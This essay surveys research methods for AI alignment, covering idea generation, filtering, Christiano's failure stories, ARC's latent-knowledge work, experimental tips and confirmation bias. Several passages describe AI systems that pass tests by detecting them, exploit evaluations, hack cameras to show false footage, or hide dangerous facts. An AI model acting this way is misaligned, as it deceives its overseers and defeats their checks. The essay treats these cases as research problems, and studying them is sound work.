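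People who produce more ideas may still not end up with a better one, because they have to choose it. Girotra and colleagues tested both producing and choosing ideas with 44 students from a product design course, who invented sports goods and household products for other students. In one arrangement, four people worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called hybrid, they worked alone for ten minutes and then together for 20. Every student tried both. A panel of business students and a panel of potential customers rated the 443 resulting ideas from 1 to 10. Each idea received at least 20 ratings from the business students and 44 from the potential customers.

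The hybrid groups averaged 28 ideas and the teams 12. The hybrid groups' five best ideas averaged 6.03 for business value, and the teams' averaged 5.18. But when the hybrid groups and teams chose their own top five, the averages were 4.63 and 4.77, which is not a significant difference. The hybrid groups kept a lead on the customers' ratings, but it shrank from 0.90 points to 0.32.

Much of the advantage disappeared because the groups' rankings correlated only weakly with the panels' rankings, at 0.16 to 0.18 for the hybrid groups and about 0.08 to 0.10 for the teams. With a correlation of 0.18, someone choosing among 28 ideas can expect to pick one about 0.36 standard deviations above average, although the best available is about 2.0 above. Doubling the number of ideas would raise the 0.36 to only 0.41, whereas doubling the correlation would raise it to 0.72.

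Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, found that people were even worse at selecting good ideas. Students in Amsterdam suggested improvements to their psychology department and picked their favourites, either alone or in groups of three. Three people working alone produced 57 ideas between them, 13 of them high in quality, while a group produced 27, of which 4 were high in quality. Yet the chosen ideas were not significantly better than the average of those available in either arrangement, so a random draw would have done about as well. The number of high-quality ideas people produced was unrelated to the originality (r = .02) or feasibility (r = .09) of the ones they picked. The students didn't notice the problem, and members of the real groups rated their satisfaction with their chosen ideas at 7.4 out of 9.

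Other results on selection are more encouraging. Of two earlier experiments that Rietzschel reviews, one found that people who had produced ideas alone went on to choose more original ones, while the other found no difference. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) conclude in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. If so, part of the problem is that participants and raters want different things, and clearer criteria might help. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2014), participants produced more creative ideas when the problem was narrow or when the instructions emphasized creativity, but only the instructions led them to select more creative ideas.

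Asking people for many ideas usually gets more of them, according to the studies Rietzschel reviews, but the extra ideas may be worse. In *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation*, Reinig and Briggs (2008) gave 14 groups of five students 40 minutes to find as many solutions as possible to a business school's problems. The usual time is 15 minutes or less. On average a group produced 38 ideas, of which 2.5 earned the top rating from two experts. Good ideas became less frequent as each session went on. Reinig and Briggs suggest that people get stuck on one line of thought, so that later ideas resemble earlier ones, or that groups run out of good solutions to some problems.

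Each session produced only two or three top-rated ideas, so the exact shape of the decline in any one group is uncertain. The students had also discussed the problem thoroughly before they began, which could have made the obvious good solutions come up early. Still, all 14 sessions showed the same pattern. The decline need not make the best idea worse, but it means doubling the length of a session adds less than the formula for independent draws predicts.

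The effect may differ between people. Friis-Olivarius and Christensen (2019), in *Not Quite Equal Odds*, asked 154 students for unusual uses of objects such as a brick or a towel. Students who listed more uses also tended to list uses that were more creative on average (r = .32), except among those who scored low on openness to experience, a personality trait. Like the publication data, this result compares different people and doesn't test the effect of asking someone for more ideas. Litchfield, Fan and Brown (2011) concluded that specific, difficult goals other than quantity can also improve idea generation.

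Students inventing products for half an hour are a poor model of alignment researchers, who know their subject and can run experiments. The two are most alike at the first screening, when a researcher picks one idea from an untested list by intuition. If researchers are anywhere near as bad at this as the students were, a longer list will help much less than a quick, informative test. There is stronger evidence, from dozens of experiments, for having people write down ideas separately before discussing them, and doing so takes almost no extra effort.

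### Random ideas and known constraints

In online discussions, some alignment researchers object that a shortage of ideas is not the main problem, because almost any randomly generated proposal would violate constraints that researchers already understand. For example, a proposal for the vault problem must not reward the reporter for saying what a person watching the cameras would believe. On this view, a newcomer who understands such constraints is far more valuable than one who produces many proposals without understanding them.

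Suppose a solution has to satisfy 20 independent constraints, and a random idea has an even chance of satisfying each one. Only about one idea in a million would satisfy them all, and with 100 constraints no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If a researcher understands 15 of the 20 and designs every proposal to meet them, one proposal in 32 would succeed. Understanding those 15 constraints therefore helps as much as producing more than 30,000 times as many random ideas.

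This calculation exaggerates the difficulty by treating each attempt as a complete success or an uninformative failure. When an idea fails, researchers can often see why. If they could check each constraint separately and keep whatever satisfied it, they would need about two attempts per constraint, or 40 in all. Real constraints interact, so fixing one failure may cause another, but a search guided by feedback is still much faster than a random one. Researchers also learn what the constraints are from this feedback, so some bad ideas are worth producing.

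Others reply that a field without an agreed paradigm needs ideas very different from the existing ones, and that several people searching separately will explore more possibilities than one. The two positions are compatible, because producing more ideas helps once a researcher understands enough of the constraints to give each idea a reasonable chance. In the example, someone who understands 15 constraints has a 27% chance of at least one success in ten independent proposals and a 96% chance in 100. Someone who understands none has about a 1 in 10,000 chance even with 100. One of the critics of random generation accepts something close to this, and would prefer a new researcher with an original programme to one who joins an existing programme, provided that both understand the problem.

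Independence also matters because people who all accept a false constraint may all exclude the right answer, and more proposals from the same people won't recover it. This is a good reason to include people with different assumptions, but anyone who rejects a constraint should be able to explain why it is wrong. If researchers constantly find that somebody else has already examined their idea, extra attempts are mostly duplicates, which is a sign that the field doesn't need more people searching.

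### Models that only appear aligned

The most worrying errors in alignment are those a filter makes consistently. A model might behave well in every test because it detects that it is being tested, but behave differently in use. A filter that scores only visible behaviour can't distinguish this model from an aligned one.

Suppose 5% of proposed training methods produce aligned models, 20% produce models that only appear aligned, and 75% produce models that visibly misbehave. The filter rejects only the last group, so one in five of the methods that pass produces aligned models. With ten proposals, there is a 40% chance that at least one produces aligned models, and with 100 the chance is 99%. But any passing method the researchers pick still has only a 20% chance of being one that does. Among the methods that pass, r is zero, so r times E(n) stays zero however large E(n) gets.

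More ideas can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a filter measures quality perfectly, except that one method in 1,000 teaches models to exploit the test. That method gets the highest possible score although its true quality is only average. Ten ideas will rarely include such a method, and the expected quality of the pick is 1.52. With 100 ideas it rises to 2.27. With 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one such method is included and gets picked, and the expected quality falls to 1.19, lower than with ten. If the method is dangerous as well as useless, expected quality falls further. The usual correlation between scores and quality, measured on a few dozen ordinary ideas, would not reveal this problem. The risk is greatest for people who generate ideas in large numbers, including with AI agents.

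A second test whose errors differ from the first's can raise the share of sound methods among those that pass, which adding more proposals cannot do. In the example where that share is 20%, a second test that caught half of the falsely aligned models and no sound ones would raise it to 33%, and one that caught nine in ten would raise it to 71%.

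## How alignment researchers test ideas and rule them out

Alignment researchers can test an idea by reasoning about how it might fail, which can uncover failures that no current model shows. They can also build a small version and see what happens, since it may fail in ways nobody thought of. Researchers disagree about how serious a flaw has to be before they should drop an idea.

### Looking for one plausible failure

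Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *My research methodology* (2021), he explains how he tests ideas on paper. He aims to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether a training method leads to this usually depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how neural networks generalize and how they change as they grow. He therefore looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out.

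He proposes an algorithm and then tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails. The story can be unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. If he finds one, he repairs or replaces the algorithm. He also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, for example because it makes a system so expensive or weak that developers would use something else. His sequence of three ideas shows how this works.

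The first idea is human feedback. An AI system watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they would show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system then searches for plans that would earn high ones. In Christiano's failure story, the system understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan that gains control of the cameras through steps people can't recognize as dangerous, such as changing configuration files to create a security hole. The cameras then show false footage that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano thought this would probably happen eventually but was far from certain, and for his purposes it only had to be possible.

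The second idea, iterated amplification, gives the people AI assistants that divide hard questions into easier ones and point out consequences they would have missed. The assisted people can then train better assistants, and the process repeats. In the failure story, the system learned about the world by searching through a vast number of possible models for one that predicts a large collection of videos. That model can also predict things the cameras don't show, such as what code is running on a computer. But the search was too large and complex to divide into pieces that assistants could redo, so the people can't access those off-camera predictions. Their system is uncompetitive if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, the system may again find a plan that ends with hacked cameras.

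The third idea, imitative generalization, is to search instead for a model that people can understand, with help, and can themselves use both to predict the videos and to work out whether someone had hacked the cameras. This time, Christiano imagined a model that describes the world only as atoms. People could predict a video by calculating how the atoms move and reading the pixels off a simulated computer. A statement about which atoms make up a camera or a person would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so a search that favours simple models would leave it out. People then couldn't use the model to learn about the things they care about, such as whether the cameras had been hacked.

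Christiano then found a contradiction in this story, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes that computer. He revised the story so that the model uses concepts that are simpler than human ones or alien to people. This removed the contradiction but not the problem, so he went back to repairing the algorithm. Adding detail therefore tests the objection as well as the algorithm, and it rules out some objections.

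This process took years, although telling these stories in order makes it look quick. An objection may be correct long before anyone has made it specific enough to act on. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised a similar objection to amplification in about 2016, asking how people who know only one language could supervise a translation. Christiano replied that until mid-2017 he had still thought amplification might work without too many big changes, and that by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. He had moved to applied work for part of that time, and he had not yet worked out exactly what a safe system would require.

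Christiano would count either of two results as a victory. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can find a failure story, which researchers should then build and test. The other is a general account of why every algorithm fails, which might reveal an extra assumption that any solution needs. In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks like it works, and said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

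Some critics think the stories involve unrealistic models, since no real network would reason only about atoms. Christiano replies that a technique that fails on simple kinds of reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated ones. A commenter objected that one story is enough to reject an algorithm, but approving one requires ruling out every plausible story, which is much harder. Christiano accepts that he will not have a proof. He expects at best some convincing arguments and several years in which people try and fail to find a flaw. He expects practical work to follow, and to take far more resources than the theory.

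### From latent knowledge to explaining networks

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) presents the method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a case where it works poorly. The builder starts with the simple reporter, and the breaker points out that it may learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. The builder might then give the human labelers AI assistants to help them label harder cases correctly. The breaker then looks for tampering that would fool the labelers even with this help.

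ARC opened the game to the public with a prize contest. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required new entries to address every counterexample ARC had already posted in the comments. These counterexamples showed newcomers the known constraints and kept people from resubmitting failed ideas. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 entries and awarded $274,000 to 32 of them.

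ARC's method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly, because they can reject most algorithms without building them, but ARC acknowledges that they may completely miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models. The theory is also hard to connect to experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as making sense philosophically but reports difficulty thinking of concrete experiments to run on current systems.

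ARC now works mainly on explaining why neural networks behave as they do. Researchers normally estimate how often a model does something by running it on many inputs and counting. This doesn't work well for rare disasters. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a test on a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal calculations, without assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. In its "matching sampling principle", ARC conjectures that for a typical network of any given design, some method of this kind does at least as well as running the network on samples.

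In a 2026 overview of ARC's agenda, one researcher describes success with a simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron. On average across networks with random weights, ARC's algorithm estimates the typical output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because the estimate has to account for the structure that training adds. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". A related plan, to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

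Christiano came back as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than an even chance. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 2021 estimate was higher, but it isn't directly comparable because it had no deadline and required only a strategy that looked sound.

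He has also described what would make ARC stop. If the second bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. This is a clearer condition for dropping a direction than the one Lakatos gave, because researchers can check it without waiting for a better rival.

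### Doing the likely failures first

Most experimental projects have several steps that all have to succeed, so researchers can save time by finding out early which one will fail. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the step that provides the most information per unit of time. Suppose one step takes a day and fails 40% of the time, and another takes five days and fails 50% of the time. A researcher who starts with the short step will need the long one only 60% of the time, so the expected total is

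1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 days

Starting with the long step gives

5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 days

The long step should come second, even though it is more likely to fail. If researchers learn the result only at the end of each step, they should sort the steps by the probability of failure divided by the time required, from highest to lowest. This ratio is 0.4 per day for the short step and 0.1 per day for the long one. The rule works for any number of steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected time spent on the others.

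Failures often become apparent partway through a step. Steinhardt's second method assumes that they are equally likely to appear at any moment, which gives a failure rate of

λ = −ln(p) / T

where p is the probability that the step succeeds and T is the time it takes. The two methods can disagree. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, the short task should come first, by a margin of six minutes. If they can appear at any moment, the long one has a slightly higher failure rate and should come first. Researchers can rarely estimate the probabilities well enough for such small differences to matter, but the rule is useful when the rates differ by a factor of four, as in the first example.

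Researchers can often avoid wasted work by running a quick check before a step that takes much longer. Before preparing a whole dataset, they can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. If a system has three components, they can temporarily replace one with a version that is given the right answers. If the system still performs badly, improving that component won't be enough to fix it. A researcher could check whether the probe that detects false statements works on a second topic before spending a month making it run on every model.

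Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. He made other changes at the same time, so his experience is only weak evidence for the rule, though the arithmetic behind the rule doesn't depend on his experience. But the rule only helps researchers order the steps they already know a project requires. If an alignment method needs a slow test for a failure that appears only in more capable models, it still needs that test after passing all the quick ones.

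### Speed and distinct attempts

Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, applies a similar rule to language models in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). Someone who wants to know whether a model can write good test questions for other models should begin by sending it 10 to 100 messages in an ordinary chat window. If that isn't enough, they should put examples in the prompt, and then try generating many answers and keeping the best. Training the model on examples comes later, and reinforcement learning, which takes more computing and more complicated code, is usually the last resort. Perez thinks a quick test can provide at least ten times as much information per unit of time as starting with a large training run.

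He also recommends keeping experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and prepare the next. Many reasonable ideas fail for reasons nobody can predict, and the first to work may be the fifth or the twentieth tried. If each distinct attempt has a 10% chance of working, someone who tries one a week has a 34% chance of at least one success in four weeks, while someone who tries one every working day has an 88% chance. As with brainstormed ideas, the gain is smaller if the 20 attempts are variations on one approach.

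A failed experiment, like the probe's failure on medicine, counts only against the version the researcher tried. Steinhardt writes that that version may be only 0.1% of the possible versions of a broad approach. A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* goes further and doubts that failed experiments can refute an abstract idea in deep learning. The commenter concludes that researchers should try many distinct approaches until they find an insight that generalizes.

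If a failure is such weak evidence against an idea, researchers need another reason to stop working on it. Perez advises switching projects when returns diminish, since there are usually plenty of other exciting ones. A reply to the reader's comment adds that language models are so new that there is nearly always an easier problem elsewhere. This is good advice for someone who wants to make discoveries, but if everyone followed it, the field could neglect the hardest parts of alignment, which somebody has to solve.

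Steinhardt suggests instead asking why each attempt failed and whether the same cause would defeat the whole approach. He once spent months on a series of attempts before realizing that they had all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had within a couple of weeks. Asking why brings experimental work closer to Christiano's method, because the researcher uses one failure to argue about many cases. It also makes better use of fast experiments. Another reader asked whether Perez's emphasis on implementation speed still makes sense now that AI agents can run experiments quickly for anyone, and suggested that the hard part is now interpreting the results and choosing a direction.

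### Worst-case and partial standards

Adam Shimi's essay on "productive mistakes", from Conjecture, takes a more generous view of flawed ideas than Christiano's method. The phrase comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's memory of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him and found good mistakes hard to make. Together they formulated the conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved in order to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi also borrows advice from the investor Paul Graham, who responds to an unimpressive start-up idea by asking how it could lead to something great.

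Shimi applies this approach to mathematical theorems about when AI systems would seek power. He suspects that they omit something crucial about how a system would use its power, but he values them because formalizing the argument exposed subtleties that the informal version had obscured. A researcher can reject a proposal and still keep a definition, a counterexample or a proof technique from it. The weakness of this standard is that almost any idea can teach somebody something. One commenter agreed with Shimi but could not find a clear answer to what researchers should aim for, if neither a complete solution nor a wild long shot is the right target. Looking for productive mistakes therefore helps researchers more in deciding what to keep from an old idea than in choosing a new one to try.

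Other researchers keep imperfect methods because they hope to combine them. If each of three safeguards misses half of all dangerous failures, and they miss them independently, only one failure in eight gets past all three. If they all miss the same half, the second and third safeguards add nothing. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that existing ways of preventing malicious behaviour are close to the second case, because many of them would stop working once people could no longer recognize such behaviour even when somebody pointed it out. Researchers who combine methods should therefore care more about whether the methods fail for different reasons than about how many they have.

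Debate is a useful test of these standards. In this proposal, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right, in the hope that one system will expose the other's false claims. Suppose they are debating whether a design for a computing cluster has a security hole. If the hole is a single line of code, the honest system can point to it and the judge can check. But recognizing the hole may depend on patterns that the system learned from vast amounts of data and can't convey in a series of short arguments, so Christiano's failure story for amplification also applies to debate.

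A researcher who follows the worst-case standard would reject debate as a complete solution and look for a way to reach the missing knowledge. One who follows a partial standard would try to measure how often judges can follow the decisive argument and use debate where they usually can. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who developed debate with him at OpenAI, differed in roughly this way. Christiano recalls that Irving was never as worried about the hard cases, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice.

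They could agree about every fact and still make different decisions. A plausible failure story is a good reason not to accept debate as a full solution, but whether debate is worth pursuing depends on how likely the failure is and how much the method helps before it fails. Shimi's standard adds another reason to pursue it, because the failure story identifies a problem that later methods have to solve.

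Christiano's recent estimates also support work on partial methods. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which leaves a 70–80% chance that they could work if people used them well enough. He thinks it makes sense for many researchers to improve these methods, and describes ARC's work as a backup plan. A critic replied in the comments that developers mostly use ordinary reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards, and that none of their methods has a real chance of working on much stronger systems. If the critic is right, the case for looking for something fundamentally different is much stronger. The worst-case standard makes most sense for researchers looking for that kind of backup, and it would be a mistake for the whole field to adopt it.

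### When iteration hides the problem

Experimental researchers improve a method by noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if people can see alignment problems and fix them one at a time, humanity will probably survive anyway. He concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases in which this process fails, where their work matters most.

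In one of Wentworth's examples, an executive pays software developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the money by removing the messages without fixing the errors. Wentworth thinks that training an AI system on human approval has the same effect. It fixes some problems, but it also favours behaviour whose faults people overlook, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. Selection for approval is enough to cause this, even without deliberate deception.

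People can also miss a problem because they don't know what to ask. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator, which works perfectly. Nobody asks whether the design can be turned into a bomb, so the system never mentions that it can. In another example, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord would need to know a lot of chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the powder could kill him. This is again the difficult case for debate, and here measuring how well judges do on questions with known answers wouldn't show how well they do on questions without them.

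Perez's advice is vulnerable to hidden problems, since a researcher who quickly improves a visible score may be improving only the score. The idea of productive mistakes is vulnerable too, because people can learn only from mistakes they notice. Christiano's method has an advantage here because a researcher can describe hacked cameras on paper years before any system could hack them. But a failure story covers only the failures someone has imagined. A theorist who never thinks to ask about bombs will also approve the generator, which is one reason Christiano wants experiments to continue alongside theory.

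In his argument, Wentworth also treats success as nearly automatic wherever iteration can work. Christiano disagrees. He thinks there is a substantial chance of an AI takeover that existing methods could have prevented if developers had applied them well. Careful work on visible problems may therefore prevent disasters that Wentworth leaves out.

Researchers can test ways of finding hidden problems by building "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to behave badly in a particular way. One team could train a model to conceal a goal, and another could try to find the goal without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often a detection method misses. A method that fails to find planted flaws is a good candidate for dropping. Finding them is a more demanding test than checking visible behaviour, but flaws that arise by themselves during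 training may be harder to find than planted ones.

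## Confirmation bias in scientific work

A good test helps only if researchers run it and believe the result, and confirmation bias can interfere with both. The textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who defined the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes.

### Wason's number rule

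In the best-known experiment on confirmation bias, an experimenter has in mind a rule about sequences of three numbers and tells the participant that 2-4-6 fits it. The participant proposes other sequences, learns whether each one fits, and announces the rule when confident of it. Most people suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8-10-12, then perhaps 20-22-24. Both fit, as would any other sequence of that kind, because the true rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake immediately, because it fits the true rule but not the participant's guess.

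Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave this problem to 29 young adults. Only six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one, and nine announced two or more wrong rules. Scientists don't seem to do much better. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists’ Argumentative Reasoning*, describe a 1977 experiment in which physical scientists, psychologists and ministers of religion did the task. Fewer than 40% of the scientists found the rule, and the ministers seemed more willing to question their own guesses.

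Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that the participants' strategy is often sound. They called it a "positive test strategy", meaning that people test cases they expect to fit (Baker, 1994, *How Scientists Reason*). A positive test can refute a guess whenever the guess includes cases that the true rule excludes. Suppose the true rule were "even numbers going up by two" and the participant guessed "any three even numbers". Proposing 2-10-4 would get a no and refute the guess. Proposing 1-3-5 would also get a no, but the participant would have expected that and learned nothing.

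Positive tests are especially efficient when a hypothesis is about something rare. Suppose a researcher thinks one neuron in a language model responds to legal text. Legal passages make up 1% of the data, the neuron is active on 1% of the data, and only half of the legal passages activate it. A randomly chosen legal passage has a 50% chance of contradicting the hypothesis, compared with about 0.5% for a passage about something else.

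The strategy misleads people when their hypothesis is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task. Suppose a team believes that a model refuses only dangerous requests. The team asks 50 dangerous questions about chemistry, and the model refuses them all. A model that refuses every question containing the name of a chemical would give the same results. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would have to ask harmless questions that name chemicals. Since researchers seldom know whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad, they should test some cases that fall outside the hypothesis once it has passed a few positive tests.

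Looking for contradictions can also fail when results are noisy. In an experiment by Michael Gorman that Baker reviews, participants tried to disprove their guesses about a rule. Those told that some feedback might be wrong were significantly less likely to find the rule, even though all of it was correct. They dismissed contradictions as errors and spent time double-checking. Researchers who train language models face a similar problem, because repeating a training run with a different random starting point can change the result.

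### Unexpected results in the laboratory

Wason's participants had no specialist knowledge to use and little at stake. *How scientists think* describes a study of people with specialist knowledge and more at stake. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university and collected data on 19 projects. Before a laboratory meeting, he asked the presenting scientist what their hypotheses were, what they thought the data meant and what they planned to do next. He recorded the meeting and then interviewed the scientist again to see what had changed.

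Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted the results that scientists presented at four meetings of one laboratory. Of 70 experimental conditions, 30 were exploratory, with no prediction. Of the other 40, 18 (45%) gave an unexpected result. Dunbar and Baker had picked this laboratory because it had many expected and unexpected results, but a larger count gave a similar figure. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings in three laboratories, which covered 165 experiments. Of 417 results, 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' expectations.

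The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of those 223 results, suspecting, for example, that they had used the wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27 (12%). They followed up 154 of the results with further experiments, and 84 occurred again. They then gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these 84 (61%) and methodological ones for the other 33.

Dunbar's chapter describes scientists more favorably, reporting that they made little attempt to explain away unexpected results. At the four meetings, these results led to 176 exchanges between group members, compared with 23 for expected results. However, the chapter analyzes only 18 unexpected results from one laboratory, so the 2004 count is a better guide to how scientists first react. People can also discuss a result at length because they hope to find something wrong with it.

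Blaming the experimental method first is often reasonable. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that a training method works, and each test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. One negative result should still leave the researcher 69% confident, but a second, independent one should lower that to 36%. The biologists' behaviour roughly fits this pattern, and 70 of the 154 results they followed up did not recur.

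A more serious problem is that the scientists treated expected results differently. Fugelsang and colleagues found that the scientists typically went straight from these to the next planned experiment. Suppose half of 100 training methods work, and a test is again wrong 20% of the time. A team that tests every method once accepts 50, of which 40 (80%) work. If the team retests only the failures and accepts any that pass the second time, it accepts 66 in total, of which 48 (73%) work. If it instead retests only the successes and accepts those that pass again, it accepts 34, of which 32 (94%) work. When accepting a bad safety method would do more harm than missing a good one, researchers should repeat the tests that gave the results they hoped for.

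### Who held on and what changed their minds

Dunbar reported in a 1995 paper, quoted in the blog post *how real science labs work* (2014), that less experienced scientists were more willing to keep a hypothesis than experienced ones. Mercier and Heintz suggest that senior scientists had learned to anticipate their colleagues' objections. But the junior scientists were usually defending their own experiments, while the lab heads were commenting on someone else's, which may partly explain the difference.

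Scientists were most likely to change their ideas substantially when a result surprised them, they believed it was not an error, and other members of the group challenged their interpretation. Dunbar recorded one such case, disguising the diseases to protect the laboratory's identity. A researcher had expected immune cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart, and cells that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but both kinds turned up in both places. The head of the laboratory asked why and, when the researcher didn't know, asked more specifically what the two kinds of cell had in common that let both into the heart. This led the group to work out that entering an organ and starting a disease must involve two separate mechanisms, rather than the single one everyone had assumed.

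Early in a project, scientists ignored results that contradicted only a minor assumption made to get an experiment working. They paid attention to early results that contradicted a central assumption of the field, and to any unexpected result late in a project. Mercier and Heintz point out that a field's central assumptions are seldom the experimenter's own, and that an experimenter can gain a lot by overturning one.

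People can also miss an explanation because they are trying to produce a particular result. Dunbar (1989), in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, taught 20 students how one gene can switch others on, then asked them to find out how a new set of genes worked. In the new set, some genes kept others switched off until a nutrient was present. All 20 students began by looking for a gene that switched others on, and their experiments contradicted this. Some distorted the logic of the evidence to keep their hypothesis, and others kept looking for the result they wanted. Only students who set out to explain the surprising results found the answer.

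Five students succeeded, and they did not run significantly more experiments than the others (the average was 16). In a second study, Dunbar let students reach their initial goal, and they then turned to the unusual results and discovered the mechanism. This suggests that an alignment team whose only goal is to make a method work should set aside time to explain the method's strangest results, even if it is doing well.

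### Belief change across a field

To see whether scientists change their minds, McDiarmid and colleagues asked psychologists how large they thought certain effects were before and after four large projects that repeated well-known experiments. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021) reports that the psychologists changed their estimates by about as much as they had predicted they would. These changes were smaller than the changes a Bayesian model (one that weighs new evidence against earlier beliefs) gave for someone who trusted the new results. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that people with a personal stake in an effect changed their estimates less.

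Reviewers can be biased against results that contradict their favoured theory. Mercier and Heintz describe an experiment in which Michael Mahoney sent psychologists a fake article whose results either supported or contradicted the theory they favoured. The psychologists were much more critical when the results contradicted it. This could be rational, because a result that conflicts with a well-supported theory is more likely to be wrong. But they also gave the unwelcome article lower ratings for how it presented its data, which has nothing to do with the theory. In a later experiment by Jonathan Koehler, scientists' ratings of welcome and unwelcome articles differed most when the criteria were vague.

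Mercier and Heintz report that, in historical studies, younger scientists were barely more likely than older ones to accept new theories. This gives little support to the physicist Max Planck's view that new theories triumph because their opponents eventually die, at least where age is concerned. Geologists developed plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, and by the end of the 1970s close to 90% of those in one American sample thought the theory was established.

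The deaths of leading scientists do seem to change what people work on, however. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields that had not lost a leader. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. Other people, many of them new to the field, published about 8% more, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

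These findings need not conflict, because they concern different decisions. McDiarmid and colleagues found that personal investment made no detectable difference when psychologists changed their estimates of an effect, which is a matter of acceptance. The study of deaths suggests that a leader's presence kept good outside work away, but the biologists who entered a field after a death were deciding what to pursue. Outsiders may avoid a field because its leader's collaborators control it, or because they expect a poor reception, even if the leader is open to persuasion. Changing an estimate on a questionnaire also requires much less of a scientist than abandoning a project after years of work.

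Alignment researchers might therefore update well on a clear result without much changing which directions the field pursues. They also have fewer clear results to update on, because they often disagree about what would count as solving a problem.

### Several hypotheses at once

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin proposed in 1890 that researchers work with several hypotheses at once so that no single one becomes a favourite. He thought that researchers become attached to their own explanations like parents to a child. Jewett, in *What's Wrong With Single Hypotheses*, quotes Chamberlin's 1897 warning against "a pressing of the facts to make them fit the theory".

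In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure called strong inference. Researchers list alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. For example, a probe trained to detect false statements might instead be detecting unusual claims or the word "not". The table shows how to tell these explanations apart.

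| Test statement | If the probe detects falsehood | If it detects unusual claims | If it detects "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use only a tenth of their brains (false but familiar) | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| A day on Venus is longer than its year (true but surprising) | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Fish are not mammals (true and ordinary) | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

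A researcher with only the first hypothesis might test the probe on a hundred absurd falsehoods, which an unusual-claim detector would also flag. But the procedure can't identify an explanation that nobody has listed. A clear result is also hard to get if the probe detects a mixture of these things.

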